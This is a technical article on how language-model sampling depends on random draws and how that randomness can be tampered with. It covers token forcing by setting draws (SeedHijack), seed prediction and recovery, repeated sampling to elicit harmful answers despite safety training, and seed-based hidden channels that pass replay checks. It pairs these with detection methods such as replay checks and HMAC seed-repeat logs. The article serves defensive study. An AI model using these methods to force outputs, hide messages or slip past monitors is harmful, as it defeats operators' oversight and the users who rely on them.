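# Detecting tampering with the randomness behind language-model token sampling

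## How does a language model use random numbers to choose its words?

A large language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A token is a word or a fragment of one. A separate piece of code, the sampler, then combines those probabilities with a random number to pick one token. This last step is called token sampling. The program appends the token to the text and repeats the process. The random value, or set of values, that decides one token is called the draw.

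Randomness lets a language model give many different answers to the same prompt, but it also makes each answer depend partly on something outside the model. Someone who controls the random draws can steer the text, and someone who can predict them can predict the text, without changing the weights, the prompt or the probabilities. Inspecting the model won't reveal either attack. Detection therefore involves checking the path that a random number takes from physical noise to the finished token.

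### From physical noise to a draw

A computer follows its instructions exactly, so unpredictability has to come from outside. An entropy source supplies unpredictable bits using a physical process and a circuit that digitises it. A UC San Diego lecture on random number generation gives oscillating circuits and quantum phenomena as examples.

Programs rarely read such a source directly. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026), a survey of randomness in machine-learning software, describes how operating systems usually collect the randomness and supply it to programs. A Unix-like system gathers thermal noise, fan noise and the timing of key presses and mouse movements into an entropy pool. It uses the pool to seed its own generator, and any program can read the generator's output from a special file, /dev/urandom. Windows fills its pool from interrupt timings and provides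 random numbers through a function named BCryptGenRandom.

Physical noise arrives too slowly for most uses. A program therefore takes one short number from the operating system, the seed, and expands it with a pseudorandom generator (PRNG), a deterministic algorithm that turns a seed into a long run of numbers that look random. What comes out is a series of integers, usually of 32 or 64 bits. Dividing a 32-bit integer by 2^32 gives a number between 0 and 1: the integer 2,662,879,724, for instance, becomes 0.62. (The finite number of possible integers leaves a tiny bias, which matters later for worn or faulty sources.) The whole chain runs:

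entropy source → operating-system pool → seed → generator → draw → sampler → token

A program can skip the first two links. If a user sets the seed to 42, the sequence contains no physical noise. PyTorch, the most common library for running neural networks, has a seed() command that takes its value from the system's random device or from the current time, according to its *Generator* documentation. Default seeds vary a good deal between programs, and some are poor.

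### Why a generator adds no entropy

Cryptographers measure the unpredictability of a source by its min-entropy, which depends only on how likely the best single guess is to be right. If the most likely value has probability p, the min-entropy is −log2 p bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of min-entropy, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.15 bits.

A pseudorandom number generator (PRNG) cannot produce output with more min-entropy than its seed. A 32-bit seed has 32 bits of min-entropy if every value is equally likely. Each seed yields one sequence of draws, and for a fixed model, prompt and settings, each sequence yields one text. There are therefore at most about 4.3 billion possible texts, and the best guess at the text has at least a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. This holds whether the text has twenty tokens or twenty thousand, because the generator derives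 every draw from the same 32 bits.

A cryptographic generator (CSPRNG) has the same limit, so a 256-bit seed can give its output at most 256 bits of min-entropy. But exploiting the pattern in that output would take an infeasible amount of computation. Prabhu and colleagues define a CSPRNG as a generator whose output no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from true randomness. An ordinary PRNG only has to pass for random in simulations and statistics, where nobody is trying to break it.

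The Mersenne Twister, a PRNG usually used in its MT19937 form, is not cryptographic. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that 624 consecutive outputs are enough to reconstruct its complete internal state, from which every later output can be calculated. Those outputs must be the raw integers, but someone reading a chatbot's answer sees only tokens, and a token reveals at most a range of values in which the draw fell. Philox and Threefry, two generators common in AI software, are not cryptographic either, and *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* (Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2025) reports practical, low-cost attacks on them.

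A small seed makes a generator insecure, whatever algorithm it uses. If a CSPRNG has a 32-bit seed, anyone who can try all 4.3 billion values and recognise the right one can reproduce its output.

### From scores to probabilities

The model's raw output is a list of scores, one per token, which practitioners call logits. They can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how sharply the high scores dominate. In the notation of Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, token i with logit z_i gets the probability

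p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that a toy model with four tokens has to continue "The cat sat on the", and that at T = 1 it gives "mat" 0.55, "sofa" 0.25, "floor" 0.15 and "roof" 0.05. At T = 0.5 the formula squares each of these and rescales them to sum to 1, so "mat" rises to 0.78 and "roof" falls below 0.01. At T = 2 it takes square roots, and "mat" drops to 0.40. As T approaches 0 the likeliest token takes everything. vLLM, an open-source engine for serving language models to many users at once, simply returns the likeliest token when the temperature is below 0.00001, and in that case the random numbers have no influence.

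Most programs also discard unlikely tokens. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) defines the two common filters. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. The program then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. In the toy example, top-k with k = 2 leaves "mat" at 0.69 and "sofa" at 0.31, while top-p with p = 0.9 drops only "roof".

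The order of these steps affects the result. vLLM applies the temperature before top-k and top-p. The sampling algorithm printed in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) filters the logits first and then applies the temperature. Top-k keeps the same tokens either way, because temperature never changes their ranking, but top-p may keep different ones. At T = 0.5 and p = 0.9, top-p keeps three of the four toy tokens if applied before the temperature and two if applied after it. Anyone who wants to recompute a token from its draw has to copy such details exactly.

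### Inverse-transform sampling

One way to choose the next token is to lay the candidate tokens' probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, draw a random number in that interval, and pick the token whose segment contains the number.

1. Add up the probabilities in a fixed order to get running totals C_1, C_2, and so on.
2. Take one draw u, uniform between 0 and 1.
3. Return the first token whose running total exceeds u.

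The toy tokens have running totals of 0.55, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00. A draw of 0.62 falls between 0.55 and 0.80, so it selects the second token, "sofa". Every draw in that range does the same, and since the range has width 0.25, "sofa" comes up a quarter of the time.

The same draw can select a different token under different settings. With top-k set to 2, the slice for "mat" extends to 0.69, so a draw of 0.62 now selects "mat". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 also makes 0.62 select "mat". A log of the draws is therefore of little use without the corresponding probabilities and settings.

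Mächtle and colleagues report that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, uses this method, with one exception. When top-p is below 1 and one token alone passes the threshold, as "Obama" presumably does after "The 44th U.S. president was Barack", llama.cpp returns that token without drawing a random number. The hundredth token of an answer may therefore depend on the generator's ninetieth output, or its eighty-fifth, depending on how many earlier tokens were chosen without a random number.

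### Gumbel-max sampling

The other common method gives every token its own random handicap and lets the highest total win.

1. For each token i, take an independent uniform number u_i and compute the noise g_i = −ln(−ln u_i), which follows what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution.
2. Add the noise to the log-probability: s_i = ln p_i + g_i.
3. Return the token with the largest s_i.

The variant in vLLM's code makes it easier to see why this picks each token with the right probability. For each token, the sampler draws a number q_i from the exponential distribution with mean 1 and divides p_i by q_i, then returns the token with the largest quotient. This is equivalent to the first procedure because −ln q_i is Gumbel noise, so ln(p_i / q_i) = ln p_i + g_i. The inverse of the quotient, q_i / p_i, behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p_i, so the token with the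 largest quotient is the one whose event happens first. When such events are independent, each has a probability of happening first that is proportional to its rate. The rates sum to 1, so the sampler picks each token with probability p_i.

Suppose the exponential noise for the four toy tokens is 1.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.70. The quotients are then 0.42, 0.63, 0.17 and 0.07, so "sofa" is chosen again, this time because its noise happened to be small.

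The logarithm in step 2 is essential. Rinberg and colleagues describe this step correctly in their text, but their printed algorithm adds the noise to the probability itself. Code that followed it would choose tokens in proportion to exp(p_i), so "mat" would have a 33 percent chance instead of 55, and "roof" 20 percent instead of 5. With a real vocabulary of many thousand tokens, the choice would be close to uniform and the output would be gibberish.

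Karvonen and colleagues write the method slightly differently, adding T times the noise to the raw logits. This selects the same token, because multiplying all the totals by T, or shifting them all by the same amount, doesn't change their order. They attribute Gumbel-max's popularity to its efficiency on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. But Gumbel-max needs a random number for every entry in the vocabulary, which may mean a hundred thousand values for each token of text, whereas inverse-transform sampling needs only one.

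One program can contain several samplers. On NVIDIA GPUs, vLLM uses its exponential method when a request sets neither top-k nor top-p, or when some request in the batch (the group that the GPU processes together) has its own seed. Otherwise it may use FlashInfer, a library of fast GPU routines. Instead of sorting the vocabulary, FlashInfer uses rejection sampling, in which it proposes a token and tries again if the filters exclude it. The developers warn that the two methods agree statistically but may choose different tokens. On one type of AMD GPU, when no request sets a filter or a seed, vLLM draws a single row of exponential noise and applies it to every request in the batch. Two users whose requests had identical probabilities at that step would get the same token.

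### Two quantities called entropy

"Entropy" has a second meaning in this field that is easily confused with the first. Token entropy is the average uncertainty in the model's next-token distribution, −Σ p_i log2 p_i, which is 1.6 bits for the toy example. It depends on the model and the prompt, and would still be 1.6 bits if the computer had no entropy source.

Token entropy can be high when the seed's min-entropy is low, and vice versa. After "The 44th U.S. president was Barack", token entropy is close to zero, so even the best quantum random number generator will not change the next word. Now suppose a model writes a story in which hundreds of continuations are plausible at every step, but the program always starts from the seed 42. Token entropy is high, but the seed's min-entropy is zero, so the same prompt produces the same story each time.

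Token entropy and seed size each limit how unpredictable a text can be. A 300-token story at 1.6 bits per token has 480 bits of token entropy. If the seed has 32 bits, only a tiny fraction of the stories that are plausible under the model can ever appear. A reader of one story would not notice, because each story that does appear looks like typical output from the model.

### Which generators current software uses

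Published accounts disagree about which random number generator each piece of language-model software uses. You et al. state that the Mersenne Twister (MT19937) is still the default in PyTorch, Hugging Face Transformers (a widely used library of ready-made models), vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. Mächtle et al. state that llama.cpp and Hugging Face use the Mersenne Twister, but that vLLM uses Philox. Most of the disagreement disappears when we take into account which processor the software uses.

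PyTorch uses different random number generators on CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. The CPU generator contains an MT19937 engine, according to a header file in the copy of PyTorch on the package host Gemfury. On NVIDIA GPUs, the built-in random routines use Philox4x32-10, according to PyTorch's documentation. The Prabhu survey finds the same division. Philox computes each block of four 32-bit values directly from the seed and a position counter instead of keeping a long internal state, so thousands of GPU threads can generate numbers without waiting for one another. PyTorch's GPU code once used MTGP32, a relative of the Mersenne Twister, but Philox replaced it, according to a thread on PyTorch's forum, *Pytorch Random Number Generation Algorithm*.

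Hugging Face Transformers normally runs on PyTorch, so it draws from the Mersenne Twister when the probabilities are on the CPU and from Philox when they are on an NVIDIA GPU. The same is true of the sampling module in NVIDIA's Megatron, which takes a PyTorch generator as input, as NVIDIA's *core.inference.sampling.torch_sampling* documentation shows. vLLM's exponential method also gets its noise from PyTorch, which uses Philox on a GPU. On most CPUs, though, vLLM's current code uses a different method, which neither paper mentions. It takes a 31-bit number from PyTorch's CPU generator for each request and expands it into noise for the whole vocabulary with SplitMix64, a small, fast generator.

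An experiment by Mächtle and colleagues is evidence that llama.cpp uses the Mersenne Twister. They generated text with llama.cpp, simulated the Mersenne Twister for all 2^32 possible seeds, and looked for the seed whose draws fitted the text. When the prompt was known, they recovered the right seed in up to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and the kind of text. The search could hardly have succeeded if llama.cpp used a different generator.

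| Software | Where the sampling runs | Default generator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | CPU | Mersenne Twister (MT19937) | Gemfury, Prabhu and colleagues |
| PyTorch | NVIDIA GPU | Philox4x32-10 | PyTorch, Prabhu and colleagues |
| vLLM | most CPUs | SplitMix64, with a 31-bit seed from PyTorch | vLLM |
| vLLM, exponential method | NVIDIA GPU | Philox, through PyTorch | Mächtle and colleagues |
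| llama.cpp | CPU | Mersenne Twister | Mächtle and colleagues |
| JAX (Google's numerical library) | CPU or accelerator | Threefry | Prabhu and colleagues |
| TensorFlow | CPU or accelerator | Philox | Prabhu and colleagues |
| NumPy | CPU | PCG64 | Prabhu and colleagues |

You et al. are right about PyTorch on a CPU but wrong about PyTorch and vLLM on the GPUs that serve most large models. Only their own statement supports their claim about TensorRT-LLM. The correction matters for planning a defence because the attack that reads 624 outputs works against the Mersenne Twister but not against Philox. Philox still offers no assurance of security, since none of the generators in the table is cryptographic.

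PyTorch users who want a cryptographically secure pseudorandom number generator have one supported option, an add-on named torchcsprng, and Prabhu and colleagues note that it has not been updated since 2021. They consider the overhead of cryptographic generators untenable for machine learning in general. Alich and colleagues present a cryptographic replacement and report a negligible effect on AI workloads as a whole. The lower estimate is easier to believe, at least for token sampling. Prabhu and colleagues are mainly concerned with training, which uses random numbers to set initial weights, shuffle data and add noise that protects privacy. A sampler needs one number per token, or one per vocabulary entry with Gumbel-max, while a large model performs billions of multiplications to compute the probabilities for each token.

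## What can someone gain by controlling or predicting the draws?

Developers train a language model to make helpful answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. But training alone can't rule out a token, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero (apart from rounding). Someone who sets the draws can therefore obtain any token that the sampler's filters leave with a nonzero probability, however small. They can obtain any text made of such tokens by doing this at every step.

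In the four-token toy model, inverse-transform sampling gives "roof" the slice from 0.95 to 1. An honest sampler picks it one time in twenty, while an attacker who always supplies a draw of 0.97 gets it every time. Even if training had cut the probability of "roof" to one in a million, a draw inside its much narrower slice would still select it. With Gumbel-max sampling, the attacker would give "roof" a large enough noise value. The model computes its next probabilities from text that includes the forced tokens, so an attacker who wants a certain kind of answer may need to force only some of its tokens.

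Controlling the draws cannot bring back a token that top-k or top-p has removed, and at a temperature of zero the draws don't matter. Because computers store numbers with finite precision, an extremely narrow slice may contain no number that the sampler could receive. If the operator runs a separate program to screen finished answers, it still screens whatever text the draws produce.

People can exploit the draws in three ways:

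- **Setting** the draws decides what the model writes. Security engineers would call this an attack on integrity.
- **Predicting** the draws reveals what the model will write, which is an attack on confidentiality.
- **Selecting** leaves every draw honest. The person runs the model many times and keeps the output that suits them.

### Setting the draws

SeedHijack, an attack published by You et al. on 8 May 2026, puts the reachability argument into practice. Its code intercepts the sampler's request for a random number, reads the model's newly computed probabilities, and returns a number inside the slice of the token that the attacker wants. The model and the tokenizer run as usual.

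In each trial, the researchers chose a string of several tokens and counted a success only if the model produced every token in it. They first tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, at every combination of three temperatures (0.7, 1.0 and 1.5) and three top-p values (0.9, 0.95 and 1.0). They ran 20 prompts with three seeds at each of the nine settings, and 538 of the 540 trials succeeded. They then tested four newer models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, two of them Qwen2 chat models and two distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. All 180 trials on each model succeeded.

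The attack is certain to work only if the target token's probability exceeds about 1.2 × 10^-7, which is roughly the precision of the 32-bit numbers involved. You et al. tried to target only tokens above that limit, and the two failures presumably involved tokens below it.

Under inverse-transform sampling, a draw from the target token's slice has to produce that token, so these success rates mainly confirm that the attack code works. For the same reason, the model's size and training shouldn't matter, and the perfect scores on the four newer models add little to the argument. The scoring also counted matching tokens and didn't measure whether a model would go on to write anything harmful or even coherent after the forced string.

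Two details of the experiment are unclear. A third of the GPT-2 trials used a top-p of 0.9, which excludes unlikely tokens. The methods supplement gives no rule for keeping targets inside that filter, so the researchers either chose fairly likely targets or applied the filter in an unusual way. They also describe an attack on the Mersenne Twister but ran it on an NVIDIA graphics card, where PyTorch's own random routines use Philox, so the program presumably got its random numbers elsewhere. If so, the experiment demonstrates injection against an inverse-transform sampler, but not against an unmodified GPU server.

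A more basic objection is that the attacker in this scenario already controls code inside the program and can read the probabilities, so they could often just overwrite the chosen token. They also don't need to predict anything. SeedHijack's first stage reconstructs the generator's internal state to calculate its future outputs, but its last stage discards the real output and substitutes a crafted number.

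Compared with overwriting the chosen token, setting the draw mainly gives an attacker a more consistent record. Both methods leave the weights and logits untouched, so an operator who compares these with a trusted copy will find nothing wrong. Suppose the operator also logs every draw and recomputes each token from the logged draw and probabilities. If the honest draw was 0.62 and the attacker overwrote "sofa" with "roof", the recomputed token will be "sofa" and won't match the output. If the attacker instead changed the draw to 0.97, the log will match the output, because 0.97 does select "roof". The operator would have to rerun the generator from its seed to discover that it never produced 0.97. If nobody logs the draws, setting them has little advantage over overwriting the token.

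An attacker might also find it easier to compromise a random-number library than the sampler, since people who review a model may never look at the library. But an ordinary random-number function doesn't receive the model's probabilities. A malicious one would have to search the program's memory for them, and code that does this is harder to pass off as innocent.

In *Blind PRNG Hijacking*, a follow-up on watermarks (hidden statistical marks that identify machine-written text), You, He and colleagues (2026) claim only that their attack is undetectable by statistical tests on the text. They accept that code signing, reproducible builds and attestation (a signed hardware statement of which code a machine has loaded) remain valid defences.

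The claim needs a similar limit for token injection. A monitor that checks only the model's probability distribution won't detect the attack, because the distribution hasn't changed. But a forced token with a probability of one in a million has a surprisal (minus the logarithm of its probability) of 20 bits, while the toy model's normally sampled tokens average 1.6 bits. A replay check, in which a trusted machine recomputes the answer from the logged seed, would probably also expose the attack. Mächtle and colleagues explain that when the prompt is known, the true seed of a normally sampled text matches it at every token. A text with forced tokens would match its logged seed only by chance.

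The direct demonstrations all come from one group, which also published *DiffusionHijack* (2026), a version of the attack that replaces an image generator's random starting noise with noise the attacker chooses. The group had not released the code for the text attack when it submitted the paper. This matters little for the reachability argument, which is arithmetic, but more for the claims about stealth and the group's proposed defence. That defence, a quantum random number generator, wouldn't help if the attacker could still replace the function that reads it.

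### Predicting the draws

Someone who can't alter the program may still be able to learn its draws. With the same model, prompt and settings, they can use the draws to compute the answer before the user sees it. They may not need to break into the machine, since Mächtle and colleagues recovered 32-bit seeds from generated text alone. Prediction doesn't change the text or the draws, so neither a replay check nor a statistical test can detect it.

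An attacker gains more from knowing the draws when the text is harder to predict without them. Someone who knows the draws predicts the text correctly every time, while someone who doesn't can do no better than guess the most likely text. The advantage, in bits, is the text's min-entropy, which may be hundreds of bits for a long story but is close to zero for "Obama" after "Barack".

Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* (2026) suggests that a password generated by a language model can depend much less on the draws than one might expect. Irregular, a security company, sent the prompt "Please generate a password" to several language models, 50 times each, each time in a new conversation. At a temperature of 0.7, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 different passwords in 50 attempts, and one 16-character password appeared 18 times.

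The passwords all followed much the same pattern, even though they mixed upper and lower case, digits and symbols, and popular strength calculators rated one of them at around 100 bits. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 often suggested several passwords per answer, and 44 of its 50 first suggestions began with a lower-case "v". In the published list, 41 of the 50 passwords from Google's Gemini 3 Flash began with "k" or "K", though Irregular wrote that almost half did. Newer models may behave differently.

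Irregular estimated the strength of Claude's passwords by counting how often each character appeared at each position, computing the entropy of each position and summing the results. This gave about 27 bits, compared with 98 for 16 characters chosen uniformly at random from 70 possibilities. For GPT-5.2, the researchers used the model's own probabilities, which OpenAI's interface provides for the five most likely tokens at each step. One 20-character password had about 20 bits, compared with about 120 for a random password of that length. An attacker can try 2^20 possibilities, about a million, in seconds on an ordinary computer if nothing limits the rate of guessing.

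Even these figures probably overstate the passwords' strength. The Claude estimate adds up the entropy of each position as if the positions were independent, but certain characters clearly go together, so the total overstates the entropy of the whole password (leaving sampling error aside). Both estimates are also averages, while an attacker will start with the most likely password. Claude's most common password made up 36 percent of the sample, which gives a min-entropy of −log2 0.36, or about 1.5 bits. With a sample of 50, the true share could be about 13 percentage points higher or lower, but even the low end gives only about 2 bits. Irregular accessed Claude through Amazon's cloud service, without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own apps, so Claude may favour different passwords in those apps.

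A perfect entropy source would not fix this. Its draws would select Claude's most likely password as often as an untampered pseudorandom generator's do, because the model gives that password such a large share of the probability. Because the problem is low token entropy, an attacker can exploit it without knowing anything about the draws, and a test of the random numbers would find nothing wrong.

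Raising the temperature doesn't help much either. At 1.0, the maximum Claude's interface allows, two of ten attempts produced the favourite password, compared with all ten at a temperature of zero. The solution is to have the model run a command such as openssl rand, which takes the characters directly from a cryptographic generator. Coding agents, programs in which a model writes and runs code, do this inconsistently. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran openssl rand when asked to "generate" a password, but made one up when asked to "suggest" one.

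### Selecting among honest outputs

The third power needs no access to the generator. If an output has probability p on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^N

which is close to Np while Np is small. A person who can run the model a thousand times can therefore make a rare output up to a thousand times likelier to appear.

The number of runs this takes depends on how exact the person's requirements are. If they want one particular 20-token sentence, and each of its tokens has a probability of one third, they should expect to need 3^20 runs, or about 3.5 billion. Someone who could set the draws would need only one. But most people don't care about the exact wording. Thousands of different texts may serve them equally well, and because the probabilities of those texts add up, they would need fewer runs to get one.

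Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested whether repeating a harmful request eventually gets a harmful answer. They gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models trained to refuse them, without using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around that training). They first recorded each model's answer when it always takes the most likely token. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per request at a temperature of 1.0 and counted the requests that received at least one harmful answer.

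| Model | Harmful when always taking the likeliest token | Harmful at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A trained model judged which answers were harmful, and over so many samples even rare mistakes add up. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark 63 percent of requests as having received a harmful answer, even for a model that never gave one. The Olmo result suggests that the judge was more accurate than this. Even if every flagged Olmo answer were a mistake, the 17.9 percent would imply an error rate of only about 1 in 50,000. At that rate, mistakes would explain at most about 18 percentage points of any other model's score. The judge may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others',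 but its error rate would have to be far higher on Llama and Qwen to explain their results.

The five models are small by current standards, and the largest commercial models may do better. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, also find that the risk of a harmful answer grows with the number of samples, and that models that look robust in ordinary tests can deteriorate quickly. Their method forecasts the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100, with about a seventh of the error of a simpler method.

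No amount of safety training is likely to bring these probabilities to exactly zero. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that such training suppresses unsafe behaviour without eliminating it. The paper points out that a one-in-a-billion failure can still happen many times by chance when a billion people run AI agents. Someone who controls the draws would need about a billion runs to produce such a failure by selection, but could produce it at the first attempt by setting the draws, provided the filters don't remove the tokens it needs.

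The size of the seed limits which outputs someone can select. With a fixed prompt and a 32-bit seed, an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 should turn up for about 430,000 of the 4.3 billion possible seeds, and an output with a probability of one in a billion should turn up for about four. At one in a trillion, probably no seed works, and the person would have to change the prompt or the settings. Someone with a copy of the model can search for a suitable seed on their own computer and then submit it once, so the operator's server log shows a single, ordinary request.

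Choosing among seeds can also distort research. Scientists increasingly use language models to label data and then run statistical tests on the labels. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, warn that a researcher can adjust the prompt, the decoding settings or the output format until the result they want appears. A researcher can vary the seed in the same way. Suppose there is no real effect, and each seed gives an independent 5 percent chance of a "significant" result. A researcher who tries 20 seeds then has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one, and the labels in the published run would all be genuine samples from the model. As their title indicates, Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers commit in advance to an analysis that uses the next model, which they can't yet experiment on.

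The choice of a seed can also carry a message. Mächtle and colleagues describe a sender who encrypts 32 bits of information, uses the result as the seed and generates an ordinary-looking text. A receiver who has the same model searches for the seed that fits the text and decrypts it. An insider could leak a 256-bit encryption key this way in eight answers. All eight would pass a replay check, because the seed, the draws and the tokens are consistent and only the way the insider chose the seed is irregular.

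## How can a seed be guessed, repeated or chosen, and how would anyone notice?

Someone who knows the seed, the algorithm and how far the generator has run can calculate the draws.

### Repeated seeds

vLLM starts from seed 0 unless the operator picks another value. The page vLLM's *Reproducibility* explains that the current engine, V1, gives every worker process this seed, so results stay consistent from one run to the next even at temperatures above zero. The operator can change the seed but can't leave it unset. In the older engine, V0, the default was no seed at all, as vLLM's earlier documentation shows.

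The developer WoosukKwon (2025) explained the change in a May 2025 pull request (a proposed code edit). When a model runs on several GPUs, each worker samples the next token separately, and unseeded workers picked different tokens. This was harmless while vLLM used only the first worker's token. But it caused problems for speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little compute proposes the next several tokens and the large model checks them.

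This is a good reason for all the workers to share a seed, but the seed needn't be 0 or stay the same after every restart. An operator can get a random number from the operating system at start-up and pass it to vLLM as the seed. vLLM also passes this number to NumPy, whose older seeding function accepts only values below 2^32, so the method probably yields at most 32 bits of min-entropy.

The risk of keeping the default depends on how busy the server is. WoosukKwon expected only the first few outputs to match across runs, because vLLM doesn't normally schedule requests in a repeatable order. An outsider can therefore predict the draws most easily just after a restart or on a quiet server. On a busy server, they know the sequence but not a particular request's position in it. If there are 30 million possible positions, that leaves about 25 bits to search.

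vLLM isn't alone in having a fixed default. The specification page UXL Foundation's *mkl rng philox4x32x10* also gives 0 as the default seed for the Philox generator in oneMKL, a mathematics library. Prabhu and colleagues found that Keras, a library for building neural networks, uses the text "global_seed".

Copying a running machine can repeat even a well-chosen seed. A snapshot of a virtual machine stores its memory, including the generator's state, so every copy started from the snapshot continues from the same point. The copies produce the same draws until something reseeds them or they use up random numbers at different rates. Containers (isolated packages of software that share one operating system) usually avoid this problem because each one starts a new process that can fetch a new seed. But if their shared configuration fixes the seed, they all start with the same one. For example,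 vLLM containers with default settings all start their generators at seed 0.

Users also repeat seeds deliberately to make their results reproducible. JAX requires them to supply every seed. Prabhu and colleagues object that this makes users responsible for security even if they know little about it.

Finally, seeds repeat by chance. If a server picks n seeds at random from N equally likely values, the probability of at least one repeat is about

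1 − exp(−n² / 2N)

If n seeds are drawn at random from N equally likely values, the probability that at least two match reaches one half when n is about 1.18 √N. This is called the birthday problem because, by the same formula, 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. The expected number of matching pairs is about n²/(2N).

| Possible seeds | Example | Seeds picked before a repeat is as likely as not | Expected matching pairs in a million | Time to try them all at a billion per second |
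|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | default in the TensorFlow version of Keras | 37,000 | 500 | 1 second |
| 2^31 | vLLM on most CPUs | 55,000 | 233 | 2 seconds |
| 2^32 | llama.cpp | 77,000 | 116 | 4 seconds |
| 2^64 | Philox4x32-10 | 5 billion | 0.00000003 | 585 years |
| 2^128 | a 128-bit cryptographic seed | 2 × 10^19 | practically none | 10^22 years |

A chance repeat does little damage by itself, since two requests with different prompts will usually get different texts even if they share every draw. An unexpected number of repeats, however, shows that something is wrong with the seeds. An operator can count repeats without storing the seeds themselves:

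1. For each request, the server computes a tag, HMAC(K, seed, position). HMAC is a standard keyed hash, a function that turns its input into a short fingerprint that nobody can reproduce without the secret key K. The position is the point in the generator's output where the request begins.
2. The server writes the tag to a log that all the machines share, because a cloned machine may never repeat itself but will repeat its twin.
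3. A monitoring program counts the matching tags and compares the total with n² / 2N.

Without the key, anyone could hash all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds and look up the tags. The log also needs to mark seeds that users chose, so that a popular value such as 42 doesn't set off an alarm.

Suppose a server handles a million requests with 32-bit seeds. Its log should contain about 116 pairs of matching seeds, give or take about 11. If it contains 60,000, the server behaves as if it had only about 8 million equally likely seeds, or 23 bits. Finding no matches would also be suspicious, because a healthy source would almost never produce that result, while a program that counted 1, 2, 3 would. With 64-bit seeds, this check would miss the same counter, since a healthy source wouldn't produce any matches either.

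The count is also weaker evidence when some seeds are more likely than others, because it measures how often two seeds match, while min-entropy depends only on the most likely seed. A result of 23 bits guarantees only 11.5 bits of min-entropy. And if an attacker controls the code that writes the log, the tags may be unrelated to the seeds the sampler used.

### Guessable seeds

A clock reading makes a poor seed because an attacker often knows roughly when a program started. Prabhu and colleagues give an example from TensorFlow Federated, software that lets many participants train one model without pooling their data. The server adds random noise to hide what each participant contributed, and it seeds the noise from its clock. A participant who can narrow the server's start time to a 10-second window, at microsecond precision, has 10 million seeds to try, or about 23 bits. They can try these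 seeds on their own computer and then subtract the noise. A token sampler with a clock-based seed would have the same weakness.

Seeds from a small range can also be recovered. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) describes a search through 100,000 possible image-generation seeds that found the right one every time, taking 85 seconds per image on average. In June 2026, Mächtle and colleagues recovered 32-bit seeds from a language model's output.

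The generated text doesn't show whether someone has guessed its seed, so the operator has to look for guessable seeds before anyone exploits them. To imitate an attacker who guesses seeds from the clock, the operator can take a seed from the server's records, compute the seed that each microsecond of the surrounding minute would have produced, and look for a match among these 60 million candidates. A 64-bit seed would match by chance about three times in a trillion, but a 32-bit seed would do so 1.4 percent of the time, so the operator should check several 32-bit seeds. The test only catches the formula the operator tries, so a search over clock readings alone will miss seeds that combine the clock with the program's process number.

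### Weak generators

An attacker who can't guess a seed may still be able to recover it from the generator's output. Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage (2020) showed this for the PCG family, which includes NumPy's default generator, in *Practical seed-recovery for the PCG Pseudo-Random Number Generator*.

Philox, the usual generator on NVIDIA GPUs, works much like a cipher. Intel (2025) describes its state as a 128-bit counter and two 32-bit keys. At each step, the generator adds 1 to the counter and scrambles it in ten rounds of multiplication and mixing with the keys. The seed supplies the keys. Philox4x32-10 therefore has at most 2^64 different key pairs, even if the seed comes from a perfect 256-bit entropy source. At a billion pairs per second per machine, trying them all would take one machine 585 years and ten thousand machines three weeks.

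Alich and colleagues list differential-linear cryptanalysis among the keywords of their paper on attacking Philox and Threefry. This technique compares the outputs for pairs of inputs that differ in a known way and looks for slightly biased combinations of output bits. A counter-based generator is a natural target because its inputs are consecutive numbers, so the differences between them are known.

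An attack that works on a generator's raw output may not work on a chatbot's text. With vLLM's exponential method, someone reading the text learns only which token had the largest quotient. Recovering a Philox key from this would probably take far more data than recovering it from the generator's raw integers, if it worked at all.

Good statistical quality doesn't show that a generator's seed is hard to guess. *Assessing the Stochastic Properties of Modern Pseudo-Random Generators for Parallel Computing* (2026) rates Philox as a very good source of 32-bit numbers, although Philox isn't cryptographic.

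Some software uses Philox even where predictability matters. vLLM includes a Philox-based function for watermarking text, with a key of up to 64 bits. A watermark is trustworthy only while its key stays secret, because anyone who recovered the key could put the mark on text the model never wrote.

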